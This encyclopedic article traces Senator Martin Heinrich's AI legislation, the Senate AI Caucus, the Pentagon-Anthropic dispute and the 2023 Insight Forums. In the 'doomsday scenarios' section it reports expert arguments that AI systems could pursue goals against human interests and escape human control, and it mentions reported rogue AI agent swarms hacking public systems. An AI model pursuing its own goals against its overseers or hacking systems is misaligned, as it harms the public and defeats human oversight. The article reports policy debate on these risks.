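# Senator Martin Heinrich on artificial intelligence: the Senate AI Caucus, his legislation and his statements on risk

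## The Senate AI Caucus and the case for public investment in AI research

Martin Heinrich, a Democratic senator from New Mexico, founded the Senate AI Caucus in 2019 with Rob Portman, a Republican from Ohio. The caucus is a group of senators from both parties who study artificial intelligence and promote bills about it. Heinrich's work since then began with federal research funding and has also covered military uses of AI, a series of expert forums in 2023 and the electricity demand of data centers. Every law that the caucus lists among its achievements dates from the weeks around New Year 2021.

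### What his committees could do and the caucus could not

Most work on a Senate bill happens in the committee that covers its subject, which can amend the bill and votes on whether to send it to the full Senate. Heinrich has sat on the Energy and Natural Resources Committee since 2013, according to Corrales Comment's *Heinrich named ranking member of Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee* (2024). He has been its ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, since January 2025. The committee oversees the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories. In 2021 he also began his fifth Congress on the Intelligence Committee and the Joint Economic Committee, according to his office's *Heinrich Appointed To Appropriations Committee*.

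The most important date in Heinrich's AI record is February 2021, when he left the Armed Services Committee for the Appropriations Committee. Armed Services drafts the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law. Weapons Complex Monitor's *Heinrich Joins Senate Appropriations Panel in New Congress* (2021) presented the move as good news for New Mexico's nuclear sites, which would still have a protector on the committee that decides funding.

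The two committees handle different stages of federal spending. An authorization law creates a program and permits a sum for it. An appropriations law then provides the money, which may be less than the authorized sum or nothing at all. Press releases about AI bills tend to call the authorized figure an "investment", but the money is available only if appropriators approve it each year.

A caucus cannot hold a binding vote or send a bill to the floor, and its members join voluntarily. Heinrich and Portman announced theirs on March 13, 2019, and MeriTalk named four other initial members: Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Gary Peters of Michigan, and Republicans Cory Gardner of Colorado and Joni Ernst of Iowa. One main aim was to connect senators and their staff with AI experts in companies, universities and the executive branch. The founders also promised policy that would balance the technology's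 risks and rewards while maintaining ethical standards. The House had had an AI caucus since 2017, as Nextgov noted in *New Session Sparks New Priorities for Senate AI Caucus*. By January 2021, the Senate group had eight members. Portman left the Senate in January 2023, and Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, replaced him as co-chair.

### The AI Initiative Act

Two months after the launch, on May 21, 2019, Heinrich introduced the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act (S. 1558) with Portman and Schatz. Defense Daily described it as the caucus's first legislation and an effort to match China's push in AI.

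The bill's text, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* (2019), is mostly about coordination. Several federal committees were already working on AI, and the sponsors thought their reporting lines could be simpler. Under their bill, the president would set up a national research initiative run by three bodies. A coordination office under the White House science office would be the contact point for universities, companies and states. An interagency committee would write a five-year strategic plan within a year, co-chaired by the Department of Energy, the White House science office, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). An outside advisory committee would judge progress, and industry could hold no more than half of its seats.

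The advertised $2.2 billion comes out exactly if one multiplies through the bill, for fiscal years 2020 to 2024:

- NIST would get $40 million a year for measurements, standards and outreach, or $200 million in all.
- NSF would fund up to five research and education centers at $20 million each per year, or $500 million. At least one center had to work on bringing AI into schools, and at least one had to be at a minority-serving institution.
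- The Department of Energy would get $300 million a year for AI research, computing hardware and up to five centers of its own, or $1.5 billion.

More than two thirds of the bill's money was for the Department of Energy. At least one of the department's centers had to go to a national security laboratory of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the nuclear stockpile. Two of the three laboratories of this kind, Los Alamos and Sandia, have their headquarters in New Mexico. Their location helps to explain why a bill about AI research gave so much of its money to the energy department, though it does not make the bill a bad one, since those laboratories own some of the largest computers in the country.

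### From a stalled bill to the defense law

The Senate referred S. 1558 to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. Schatz sat on the committee, but Heinrich and Portman did not. The referral was the bill's last action, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, and the bill expired at the end of that Congress.

Heinrich also filed the whole bill as an amendment to the NDAA for fiscal year 2020. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act*, the amendment as filed, matches the text of S. 1558, including its typing errors ("Ech year" for "Each year"). Filing an amendment does not guarantee a vote on it, and that year's defense law passed without the text.

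Members of Congress add provisions to the NDAA that would otherwise never get floor time because, unlike most bills, it reliably passes. The Senate had approved one for 59 straight years, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee's *H.R.6395* (2020). For the fiscal 2021 law, the two leaders of the House Armed Services Committee reported working through almost 2,200 provisions, with contributions from nearly half of all House members, according to GovCon Wire's *Reps. Adam Smith, Mac Thornberry Announce Bicameral Agreement Over FY 2021 NDAA* (2020). A Senate aide who spoke to Nextgov about the AI bills called the practice partly a "symptom of gridlock", but added that many of the AI bills did have a national security side.

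The House got an AI initiative into the defense bill. On March 12, 2020, Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, and Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, its senior Republican, introduced H.R. 6216, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat, then offered an amendment drawn from it when the House Armed Services Committee was drafting its defense bill. The House Science Committee recounts this history in *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Applaud Passage AI Initiative* (2020), where it thanks the Senate Commerce Committee and the Armed Services committees but does not mention the Senate AI Caucus.

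The Senate's defense bill had no equivalent, and the Computing Research Association recalled in *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Inches Closer to Passage* (2020) that nobody was sure the House text would survive negotiations between the chambers, though it did. President Trump vetoed the NDAA for reasons unrelated to AI research, and Congress overrode him, the House by 322 to 87 on December 28, 2020 and the Senate by 81 to 13 on January 1, 2021, as Inside Global Tech reported in *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021). The AI initiative begins at section 5101 of the law, P.L. 116-283.

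### Whose wording became law

The law firm DLA Piper credited both chambers in *Landmark artificial intelligence legislation advances toward becoming law* (2020), writing that the AI division "draws heavily" on H.R. 6216 as well as S. 1558. It also relayed the negotiators' official explanation that the provision existed only in the House version and the Senate accepted it with changes. Comparing the three texts supports the official explanation more than the shared credit.

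The definition of artificial intelligence is a good test of which bill the law drew on, because drafters rarely write the same one by chance. S. 1558 has five alternative definitions, among them a system "designed to think or act like a human". The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) has a single definition, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. The law, as codified in the United States Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), copies the House definition word for word. It also takes the House bill's title, its name for the coordinating office and three of its four stated purposes, omitting only the aim of maximizing AI's benefits for all Americans.

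The research centers went the same way. In place of a fixed number of NSF centers with places reserved for schools and minority-serving institutions, the law has the House's open-ended network of AI research institutes, which any agency may fund. The cap on industry members of the advisory committee disappeared. The money, too, is the House's:

| Five-year authorization, in billions of dollars | S. 1558 | H.R. 6216 | Enacted law |
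|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 0.50 | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| Department of Energy | 1.50 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| NIST | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | none | none | 0.01 |
| Total | 2.20 | 6.34 | 6.35 |

The Senate bill covers fiscal years 2020 to 2024 and the House bill covers 2021 to 2025. The enacted column uses the Computing Research Association's figures. The total nearly tripled, but the Department of Energy's share was less than Heinrich had proposed for it. Three quarters of the authorized money was now for NSF, which mostly funds universities.

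The law retains mainly the structure of S. 1558, with a coordinating office under the White House science office, an interagency committee that writes a strategic plan, and an outside advisory committee. Heinrich's bill proposed these bodies ten months before the House bill did. Some phrases also match closely, and all three texts make the office a point of contact "to exchange technical and programmatic information". But Heinrich's claim to the design is weaker than these similarities suggest, because the National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018 had already set up the same three kinds of bodies for quantum research, and both chambers could have borrowed from it. The House also had its own AI research bill, the GrAITR Act, in April 2019, a month before S. 1558.

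The negotiators added the coordination of civilian, military and intelligence research as a purpose, created a subcommittee on AI in law enforcement, and set the whole initiative to end on January 1, 2031, ten years after enactment. Neither bill had included these provisions. The negotiators also made the institutes "subject to the availability of funds appropriated for this purpose", a condition missing from the House bill's section on the institutes.

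Section 5106 created a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would provide shared computing power, data and tools to researchers outside the large companies. Neither S. 1558 nor H.R. 6216 contains this section. It comes from the National AI Research Resource Task Force Act, which Portman and Heinrich sponsored in the Senate in 2020. The House had also put that act into its defense bill, as CSET, a Georgetown University research center, noted in *Congress Advances Plethora of S&T Provisions in NDAA*. In *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021*, Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, claims a leading role in shaping the section. The caucus has a stronger case for credit for this section than for the initiative itself.

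### Fifteen bills

The Senate AI Caucus claims in *Artificial Intelligence Caucus* that 15 of its bills have become law since 2019. It names five, starting with the AI Initiative Act, and cites sections 5101 to 5105 of the defense law as evidence that the act became law.

That entry is literally wrong but defensible as a loose description. S. 1558 never left committee, and the sections in question take their name and most of their wording from another bill. But the Senate aide told Nextgov that the caucus had worked "hand-in-hand" with the House Science Committee for many months, and someone in the Senate had to accept a House provision that had no Senate counterpart. Such negotiation can matter more than sponsorship, though it happened mostly in private, and the main public account of it comes from an aide with an interest in the story.

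The other named entries are the AI in Government Act, which passed in a year-end spending package, the NAIRR task force, a yearly Homeland Security report on deepfakes, and the AI for the Armed Forces Act on military training. In January 2021, Portman counted eight bills that had become law in 2020 alone, so a total of 15 by now is plausible. But ten of them are unnamed, so nobody can check the total from the caucus's list, which in July 2026 still included senators who had left office. The number is best read as a count of laws that contain something a caucus member had proposed.

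### From a task force to a standing resource

The 2021 law created a task force of twelve people, four each from government, universities and private organizations, to decide whether the NAIRR was feasible and to write a plan for it. The plan had to cover who would own the resource, how it would reach researchers across the country, what security and civil rights protections it needed, and who would pay. The task force would disband ninety days after its final report.

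Heinrich's later research bills address that gap. In 2023 he introduced the CREATE AI Act with Rounds, the Republican Todd Young and the Democrat Cory Booker, to establish the NAIRR in law as a permanent resource. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and its supporters reintroduced it in April 2026. The AI Grand Challenges Act, which has not advanced since it was introduced in February 2026, would have NSF offer prizes for using AI to solve specified hard problems. The 2021 law already directs NSF to run prize competitions, but only "as appropriate", so the bill would make an optional activity a definite program.

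Heinrich and Rounds launched the American Science Acceleration Project in 2025 with the goal of making American science ten times faster by 2030, and they began by asking the public for ideas. The project is less specific than the other proposals in this section. A tenfold speedup is hard to define or measure, and the project has no money of its own. Anything that comes of it will need authorization and appropriation, as the other proposals do.

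### The argument for public money, and the objection

Heinrich's own argument in 2019 was mainly about other countries. When he filed his amendment, he warned that leaving AI development to other nations would put "ethical, safety, and privacy principles" at risk, and he pointed to China's use of AI surveillance against the Uighurs, as his office reported in *Heinrich Files Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as Amendment to Defense Bill*. This argument assumes that whoever leads in AI will shape the norms for its use. That may be true, but it supports American AI in general and would justify subsidizing a large company as easily as funding a university.

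The case for making this capacity public is about access. Johnson and Lucas wrote in the findings of H.R. 6216 that academic and government researchers, and much of the private sector, have limited access to the data, computing power and test environments they need to design safe and trustworthy systems. The aide who spoke to Nextgov argued that nobody should have to live in Silicon Valley or work in a national laboratory to use a supercomputer. Access also matters for safety, because if only the developers can afford to run large experiments, nobody else can check their claims for the government.

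Critics on the left objected early that such bills benefit the industry. *U.S. artificial intelligence strategy*, an article in the socialist outlet People's World, summed up S. 1558 in its headline as "Tech monopoly with a dash of job creation rhetoric". The bill's text helps explain the criticism. It would fund research on bias, accountability and measures of safety, but it puts no duty on any private developer. Its NIST section calls for the standards "necessary to advance commercial development of artificial intelligence applications", which presents them as support for industry rather than as a safeguard.

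The objection that Congress paid for growth before it wrote rules also fits the 2021 law, with some qualifications. The law directed NIST to produce a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, as the House bill had proposed. The negotiators' explanatory statement, which is not binding, also said the initiative should help to prevent harmful systems, including "artificial general intelligence systems that become self-aware or uncontrollable". The House bill's one firm demand, which applied to academics rather than companies, was that every applicant for an NSF grant submit an ethics statement, with foreseeable risks to society among its suggested contents. The final law only asks NSF to report on options for requiring one.

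Supporters can answer that research and rules do not compete for the same money, and that a regulator with no outside experts will write bad rules. Some groups that want strict rules seem to accept this. One is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. Its *Turning Vision into Action* (2024) responded to the policy report that Heinrich and three other senators had published that May, which set a target of at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research. *Turning Vision into Action* has a chapter on supporting American innovation, as well as chapters on testing advanced systems and on legal liability.

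How well the answer works depends on who gets to use the computers and for what. A NAIRR that gave outside researchers enough computing power to test the most capable models would meet much of the objection. The 2021 law required the task force to assess security, privacy and civil rights, but it didn't set aside a share of the resource for safety work. Without such a share, most of the capacity would probably go to ordinary AI research, which is useful but also speeds up AI progress.

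## Military and intelligence uses of AI

Heinrich has argued since 2020 that the armed forces should adopt AI faster, and his military bills deal mostly with the people who would choose, build and operate it. When he introduced the first bill, he said the Defense Department had to use "the tools at their disposal to recruit the next generation of AI professionals", as MeriTalk reported in *Senators Introduce DoD AI Workforce Development Bill*. His 2021 bills added outside review of government AI systems and support for AI safety research. In *Heinrich, Portman Announce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Bills*, his office quoted him as saying that AI brought "both opportunities and challenges for our nation's security" and that the government should build its capabilities while increasing public trust. He relied on competent staff and careful checking, and none of the provisions his office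 announced would have banned a particular military use.

### The commission behind the bills

Most of these ideas came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in the defense law for fiscal 2019. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was its chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was its vice chair. The commission planned its final report for March 2021 but published some proposals a year early, in its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), so that Congress could use them in that year's defense bill. One of these proposals, a task force on shared computing for researchers, became section 5106.

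The commission concluded that the government already had most of the legal powers it needed to hire AI specialists but used them badly. Hiring often took six months or more, and candidates took other jobs in the meantime. Human resources staff had told accomplished programmers that they were underqualified. Even if a technical team picked the right person, civil service rules could restrict the offer. A 19-year-old with a proven record in AI competitions, for example, could enter only at GS-7, a junior grade on the federal pay scale.

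Two commissioners worked for companies that stood to gain if the military bought more computing. Andrew Jassy then ran Amazon's cloud business, and Safra Catz ran Oracle. Their interests are a reason for caution about the commission's general call for speed. The objection is weaker for the recommendations Heinrich took up in 2020, because a government with its own AI specialists is a better-informed customer and depends less on its contractors.

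### The AI for the Armed Forces Act

Heinrich and Portman introduced the *Artificial Intelligence for the Armed Forces Act of 2020* (S. 3965; U.S. Senate, 2020) on June 16, 2020, three months after the commission published its proposals. Each of the bill's six substantive sections follows a recommendation from March and uses the same numbers. The bill authorized $2.5 million for a training course for recruiters and hiring managers, with 20 percent of them to be certified in the first year and another 10 percent each year until the department reached 80 percent.

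The Senate AI Caucus cites two sections of the fiscal 2021 defense law, 1751 and 594, as the enacted version.

| What the bill proposed | What the fiscal 2021 law did |
|---|---|
| The director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office, reports to the defense secretary or the deputy secretary | Section 232 has the director report to the deputy secretary |
| The director holds three-star rank | Not in the sections the caucus cites |
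| Recruiters and hiring managers take a course on AI and on hiring powers | Not in the sections the caucus cites |
| The department issues new guidance on direct hiring of AI specialists | Section 1751, in a softer form |
| Senior officers and officials may waive civil service qualification standards for AI jobs | Absent from section 1751 |
| The military's aptitude test for recruits gains a subtest on computational thinking | Section 594, as an add-on test |

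Direct hiring lets an agency skip parts of the usual competition for federal jobs. *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title XVII, Section 1751*, reproduced by ETO AGORA, gave the defense secretary 180 days to review the department's guidance on direct hiring. Any new guidance had to tell human resources staff to use direct hiring as much as possible and to prefer panels of technical experts when judging applicants. It also had to encourage paying bonuses to employees who refer good candidates and reviewing applicants' past work instead of relying on résumés. The department then had to report to Congress on whether hiring had become faster and whether managers thought the new staff were better.

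The bill would have required new guidance in every case, whereas the law requires it only "where beneficial". Losing the waiver probably mattered more, because section 1751 lets a panel of programmers decide that the 19-year-old is the best applicant but gives nobody the power to waive the rules that keep him in a junior grade. The commission had treated assessing applicants and setting their grade as separate problems, and Congress addressed only the first in this section.

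Section 594 of the bill directed the department to create a special test of computational thinking for military recruits, as part of the main aptitude test. Computational thinking includes breaking a problem into parts, recognizing patterns and writing algorithms. The department would use the results to place recruits in careers, as it does with the existing scores.

One of the two sections is about hiring and the other is about testing recruits, so the caucus describes them poorly when it says they "codified AI training recommendations for the military". The bill did contain a training program, but neither section includes it. The caucus does not mention section 232, which did almost exactly what the bill's first section proposed. The center's director had previously reported to the department's chief information officer, according to Stanford HAI.

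The close wording does not prove that Heinrich's bill was the source of these sections, because the commission attached draft legislative language to its recommendations and any member of Congress could use it. Section 241 of the same law, on tests of programming and AI skills, resembles another of the commission's proposals that is not in Heinrich's bill, so others were clearly drawing on the same document. The better evidence for his influence is that the Senate sent S. 3965 to the Armed Services Committee while he was a member.

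### The two bills of 2021

After the commission's final report, Heinrich and Portman announced the Artificial Intelligence Capabilities and Transparency (AICT) Act and the Artificial Intelligence for the Military (AIM) Act. The AIM Act was the narrower of the two and would have improved teaching about AI and other new technologies for junior officers and department leaders. The AICT Act, as Senator Heinrich's office summarized it, had five main parts:

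- The Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies would each have a chief digital recruiting officer, who would look for technical staff in companies and universities.
- A pilot fund of $50 million would help promising military AI projects get from prototype to use.
- The Defense Department would write a plan for the resources it needed to develop, test, field and continuously update AI applications.
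- Congress would state its view that NSF should make AI safety and AI ethics focus areas for new research institutes.
- NIST would set up an accreditation process for organizations that review AI systems used in defense, energy, intelligence and the FBI. The reviewers would look for effects on Americans' privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

Neither bill passed on its own, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. The proposal that most clearly became law was the recruiting officer. President Biden signed the fiscal 2022 defense law on December 27, 2021, as Stanford HAI noted in *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* (2022). Section 909 of the law gave the Pentagon 270 days to appoint the officer. The text in Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021) made the officer responsible for finding gaps in digital skills and recruiting civilians to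 fill them. The officer also had to help train human resources staff in the available hiring powers, which revived part of the course Heinrich had proposed in 2020.

Section 909 is at most a partial success, because it applies only to the Defense Department and its requirement expired on September 30, 2025. Heinrich and Portman are a likely source because the section matches the AICT Act, but it does not name its sponsors, and others could have drawn on the commission's reports, which were available to everyone. Other parts of the two bills may have entered later laws under different names.

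The safety and transparency provisions varied considerably in strength. The NSF provision was a "sense of Congress", a nonbinding statement of opinion. NIST accreditation would have done more by creating a group of reviewers with a recognized qualification to examine systems that the public cannot see. But the summary describes only a way to certify reviewers and identify harms, with no requirement that an agency stop using a system that failed a review. Because the provisions focused on Americans, they also left out most questions about AI weapons, such as how reliably a system can tell a soldier from a civilian abroad.

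### What the change of committee meant

Heinrich was on the Armed Services Committee for the 2020 bill but had moved to Appropriations by the time he announced the 2021 bills. He therefore no longer had a vote when Armed Services drafted the defense bill, though he could still offer amendments on the Senate floor or persuade a member of the committee to propose his text.

Heinrich's bill would have sent the report on AI hiring to the "congressional defense committees", a term that covers both Armed Services and Appropriations. Section 1751, as enacted, names only the Armed Services committees. A month after it became law, Heinrich left the Senate Armed Services Committee for Appropriations, so he was no longer on a committee that would receive the report. Section 909 used the broader term, so the recruiting officer's annual briefings also went to the Appropriations committees.

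In return, he gained a say in whether programs like the $50 million prototyping fund receive money. Appropriators can also bar an agency from spending money on a specified purpose, which makes the seat useful to a senator who wants to limit military AI. Heinrich's bills, however, had mostly tried to build it up.

He also kept his seat on the Intelligence Committee, which oversees secret programs and drafts the yearly Intelligence Authorization Act, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to the defense bill. In July 2025 he announced his vote against the fiscal 2026 version. He said it failed to protect Americans' legal and constitutional rights at a time when the Trump administration was disregarding the law, according to Quiver Quantitative's *Senator Martin Heinrich Issues Statement on Opposition to 2026 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2025), a machine-written summary of his press release.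 He objected that the bill weakened the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, allowed arbitrary dismissals of intelligence professionals and did too little about the director's politicization of intelligence.

That summary does not list AI among the reasons, so the vote should not count as a vote on AI policy. The vote is still relevant to his approach to AI, because reviews like those the AICT Act proposed depend on officials who can report an unwelcome result without losing their jobs. Heinrich said in 2025 that intelligence officials lacked that protection.

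Congress still uses the defense bill to make AI policy. In *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, Toh (2025) wrote that the fiscal 2026 law would affect the use of AI in warfare and intelligence for decades. The caucus's list of achievements includes no provision from that law, and none of the law's AI provisions can be clearly traced to Heinrich. The list is incomplete, so the omission is weak evidence that he had no part in the law.

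### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Defense Department and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, fell out over who decides what a military AI system may do. The department wanted its AI contractors to replace their usual terms with permission for "all lawful purposes", according to *Letter to DoD on AI Vendor Intimidation* (2026), from Senator Markey's office. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on using its model for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement, as Axios reported in *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026).

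Anthropic was willing to do some military work. It had reportedly offered its systems for missile and cyber defense, and the Pentagon had reportedly used Claude in the operation that seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Threatens Retaliation If Anthropic Bars Use of AI for Mass Surveillance*. The Pentagon threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract, label the company a "supply chain risk" and force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. The Pentagon applied the label in March.

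Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to bring AI quickly into everything the military does and demanded unrestricted access to AI companies' technology. A Pentagon official told reporters that the demands had "nothing to do with mass surveillance and autonomous weapons being used". A reasonable argument for the department's position is that elected governments should decide how to use force within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful operations. A commander also needs to know before a mission that the software will be available.

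Six Democratic senators made the opposing case on March 25, 2026, in letters to other AI companies, including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and xAI. In the letters, which Senator Warner's office (2026) published, they argued that "any lawful use" offers little protection when the department sidelines its own military lawyers. They pointed out that the law reserves the supply chain label for the risk that an adversary might sabotage a system, not for a contractor that asks for limits in its contract. They also criticized the department's January 2026 AI strategy for leaving out governance, citing the NSCAI's final report among the documents that had treated it as central.

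Much of the disagreement is about what should happen until Congress acts. If the law clearly banned the two uses, a promise to obey it would cover most of what Anthropic wanted. While the law remains unclear, Anthropic's contract terms are a weak substitute, because the department can turn to a supplier that asks for fewer restrictions. The six senators wrote that Congress is ultimately responsible for setting binding limits. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had already called for "strong, binding AI governance mechanisms," according to Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026).

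No public statement by Heinrich on the dispute is readily available. He was not among the six signatories, but neither were most Democratic senators, so his absence is no evidence of his view.

His earlier proposals would have helped with only part of the problem. Accredited reviewers could have examined whether a military or intelligence system enabled mass surveillance of Americans, and better technical staff could have judged whether a model was reliable enough for a weapon. But nothing in the announced provisions would have stopped the department's leaders from reading the reviews and going ahead anyway. Heinrich's bills were based on the assumption that the department wanted to use AI responsibly but lacked the people and methods to do it, an assumption the six senators were no longer willing to make.

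By March 2026 Democrats were drafting limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and Adam Schiff of California was considering using the next defense bill to pass them, a source told Axios. Heinrich no longer helps draft that bill in committee, but his seats on the Intelligence and Appropriations committees would let him address surveillance through the intelligence bill or seek to deny funding for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

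## The AI Insight Forums, the 2024 Roadmap and Heinrich's view of AI risk

In 2023 Heinrich joined an effort to prepare the Senate to write laws on AI, including the commercial systems that his military bills had not covered. Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Democratic majority leader, led a working group with Heinrich, Rounds and Todd Young. The four senators held three briefings for their colleagues that summer and nine AI Insight Forums from September 13 to December 6. In May 2024 they published a policy report known as the Roadmap.

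### Who took part

The Insight Forums were closed discussions in which outside experts argued with one another while the four senators moderated, unlike committee hearings, where senators question witnesses in public. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group invited every senator, and by its count more than 150 experts took part. Topics included jobs, elections, copyright and national security.

Heinrich's office counted 22 experts at the first forum, but the Roadmap's appendix lists 31. Of those 31, 15 worked for technology companies, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang. Three were union leaders, and one was a university researcher. The November 1 forum on work had a broader mix of participants, including economists, employers and unions of nurses, electricians and hotel staff.

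Two 2023 press releases from Senator Martin Heinrich's office, *Heinrich Convenes First Bipartisan Senate AI Insight Forum* and *Heinrich Convenes Second Bipartisan Senate AI Insight Forum Focused on Innovation*, credit him generously by putting him first in the headline. They also call the four senators "Leader Schumer's bipartisan working group", so he is best described as a co-host. After the first forum, he praised "just how nuanced" the conversation was. After the second, on October 24, he called for "sufficient guardrails in place to minimize AI's risks" but did not name any.

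### The forum on doomsday scenarios

The eighth forum, on December 6, 2023, was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, lists 15 outside participants, including Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Aleksander Madry of OpenAI and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) assigned the first hour, on long-term risks, to himself and Young, and the second, on solutions, to Rounds and Heinrich. The meeting was closed, so the participants' written statements are the best guide to what Heinrich heard.

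Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. In *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) argued that developers would probably soon build systems that outperform people at most mental tasks. Developers train such systems rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody really understands why they act as they do or can reliably choose their goals. If a more capable system has goals that conflict with human interests, people will probably lose control of it. He thought human extinction was the most likely result of building such systems before solving alignment, though he did not think the AI of 2023 posed that threat.

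He asked for a federal office that could license frontier models, the most capable models of their time. He also wanted mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities and a registry of advanced AI chips, because computing power is the hardest resource to obtain. He wanted an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, also warned about loss of control, but put more weight on who should bear the burden of proof. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he compared powerful AI to a new drug, which regulators treat as unsafe until the manufacturer shows otherwise. A company has a strong reason to pay for safety research if it must demonstrate safety before full training and release, but gains little by looking for dangers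 if finding them is the government's job. Bengio also wanted the government to be able to stop development, and a regulator to have a one-way off-switch for unsafe systems.

Other participants doubted that such measures were needed. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, compared talk of "God-like AI" with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. But in her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, she conceded that policymakers couldn't know which experts were right. She suggested an institute to develop tests for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. The institute would also raise the alarm if anyone built AGI, though that would be too late if Bourgon's argument is correct.

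Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, objected to regulating the technology at all. In *AI is a General Purpose Technology with numerous beneficial uses*, he compared large models to powerful electric motors, noting that governments regulate cars and medical devices, not horsepower. He also gave a leading AI system less than a 0.1 percent chance of choosing a goal that involved wiping out humanity, other AI systems less than a 1 percent chance of failing to stop it, and the rogue system less than a 1 percent chance of gaining the means. Multiplying these figures gives a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction over a century.

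The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the inputs, and Ng himself called some of the assumptions behind them debatable. A system capable of planning such a thing might also be good at hiding from other systems and gaining access to weapons, so the later steps may be much easier once the first has happened. With a 1 in 10 chance at each step, the same method gives a probability of 1 in 1,000.

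Ng's evidence for the first step was that current models already tended to obey the law and avoid harm. In *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, Ng (2023) described giving GPT-4 a function that would supposedly start a nuclear war and asking it to cut carbon emissions. It never used the function, and chose options such as a publicity campaign. That was reasonable evidence about GPT-4, but it now looks like poor evidence about AI in general. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) reported that by September 2026 two senators were writing to congressional leaders about "rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites and systems".

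Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was another skeptic of broad AI rules. A month before the forum, he had signed a letter warning President Biden that his executive order on AI could hold back open-source developers, who let others download and modify their models. Bengio wanted a regulator to decide whether a company could release a powerful model this way.

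Attendees described a clear divide over how serious the risks were, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Young told reporters there were "many gradations" between doomsday and no doomsday, and that Congress needed a way to measure them.

### Which requests reached the Roadmap

| Request | Who made it | Closest recommendation in the Roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Government power to stop a dangerous model | Bengio, Bourgon | None |
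| Licenses for frontier development | Bourgon | None |
| An off-switch for regulators | Bengio | None |
| Proof of safety before full training and release | Bengio | Committees should work out when to require evaluation before deployment |
| A registry of advanced chips | Bourgon | No registry, but committees should study security mechanisms built into chips |
| Money to enforce export controls | Bourgon | Funding for staff and data systems at the bureau in charge of them |
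| An institute to detect AGI | Omaar | No institute, but committees should define AGI and assess its likelihood and risks |
| Money for NIST to study AI risks | Ng, Bourgon | Funding for NIST, including its AI Safety Institute |
| Rules for uses of AI, not for the technology | Ng | Case-by-case requirements for high-risk uses, plus a risk regime based on capabilities |

The senators accepted requests for money and study but none of the requests for power over developers. This doesn't show that they rejected the argument about loss of control, which they mentioned in their introduction as "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios". They wrote that experts didn't agree on what AGI was or at what point someone would have achieved it, and asked committees to settle those questions before designing a policy.

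The senators took a middle position on how to decide which models are risky. Bengio favored the computing power used in training as a rough indicator, which Ng called flawed. The senators preferred to judge models by what they can do, but allowed for "proxy metrics" where tests could not yet measure this directly.

### The Roadmap's recommendations and its critics

The roadmap's best-known recommendation, at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI innovation, came from the NSCAI's final report. The senators wanted Congress to reach that level as soon as possible, with emergency appropriations to cover the shortfall. Heinrich sat on the Appropriations Committee, which would have had to approve the money. The funding priorities included the NAIRR, prize competitions, chip research and the Department of Energy's laboratories.

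The four senators also supported a comprehensive federal privacy law and wanted existing consumer protection and civil rights laws to apply to AI, even when a system is too opaque for anyone to explain its decisions. They asked committees to write legislation on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and to consider banning social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behavior. They proposed a framework for deciding when a model would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear weapons information.

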